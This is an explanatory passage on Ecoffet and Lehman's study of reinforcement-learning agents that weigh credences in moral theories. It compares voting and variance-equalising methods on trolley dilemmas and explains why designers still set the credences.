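One voting method gave each theory a budget of votes and trained it to use them to its own advantage. Agents using this method almost never diverted the trolley, because they took the option ranked highest by whichever theory had the higher credence. The other method equalised the variance of the theories' scores. After this adjustment, for a single decision with the scores above and equal credences, diverting the trolley averages about 0.49, compared with −0.21 for doing nothing and −0.27 for pushing the man. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents using this method also chose the compromise of diverting the trolley when the credences were fairly close.

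Equalising the variance created another problem. In a simpler dilemma, the agent could only divert the trolley towards one person or do nothing. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that both theories ranked last, the agents did nothing in many situations where they had previously diverted the trolley. Doomsday's utilitarian score of −300 was so low that, once the variance was equalised, the utilitarian difference between the other two options hardly counted.

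Ecoffet and Lehman also described how to train an agent under many different credences in moral theories, so that its designers could change them later without retraining it. Such an agent can learn from experience where the trolley will go, but its designers have to decide how much credence each moral theory deserves until someone finds a way for the agent to revise its credences from experience.
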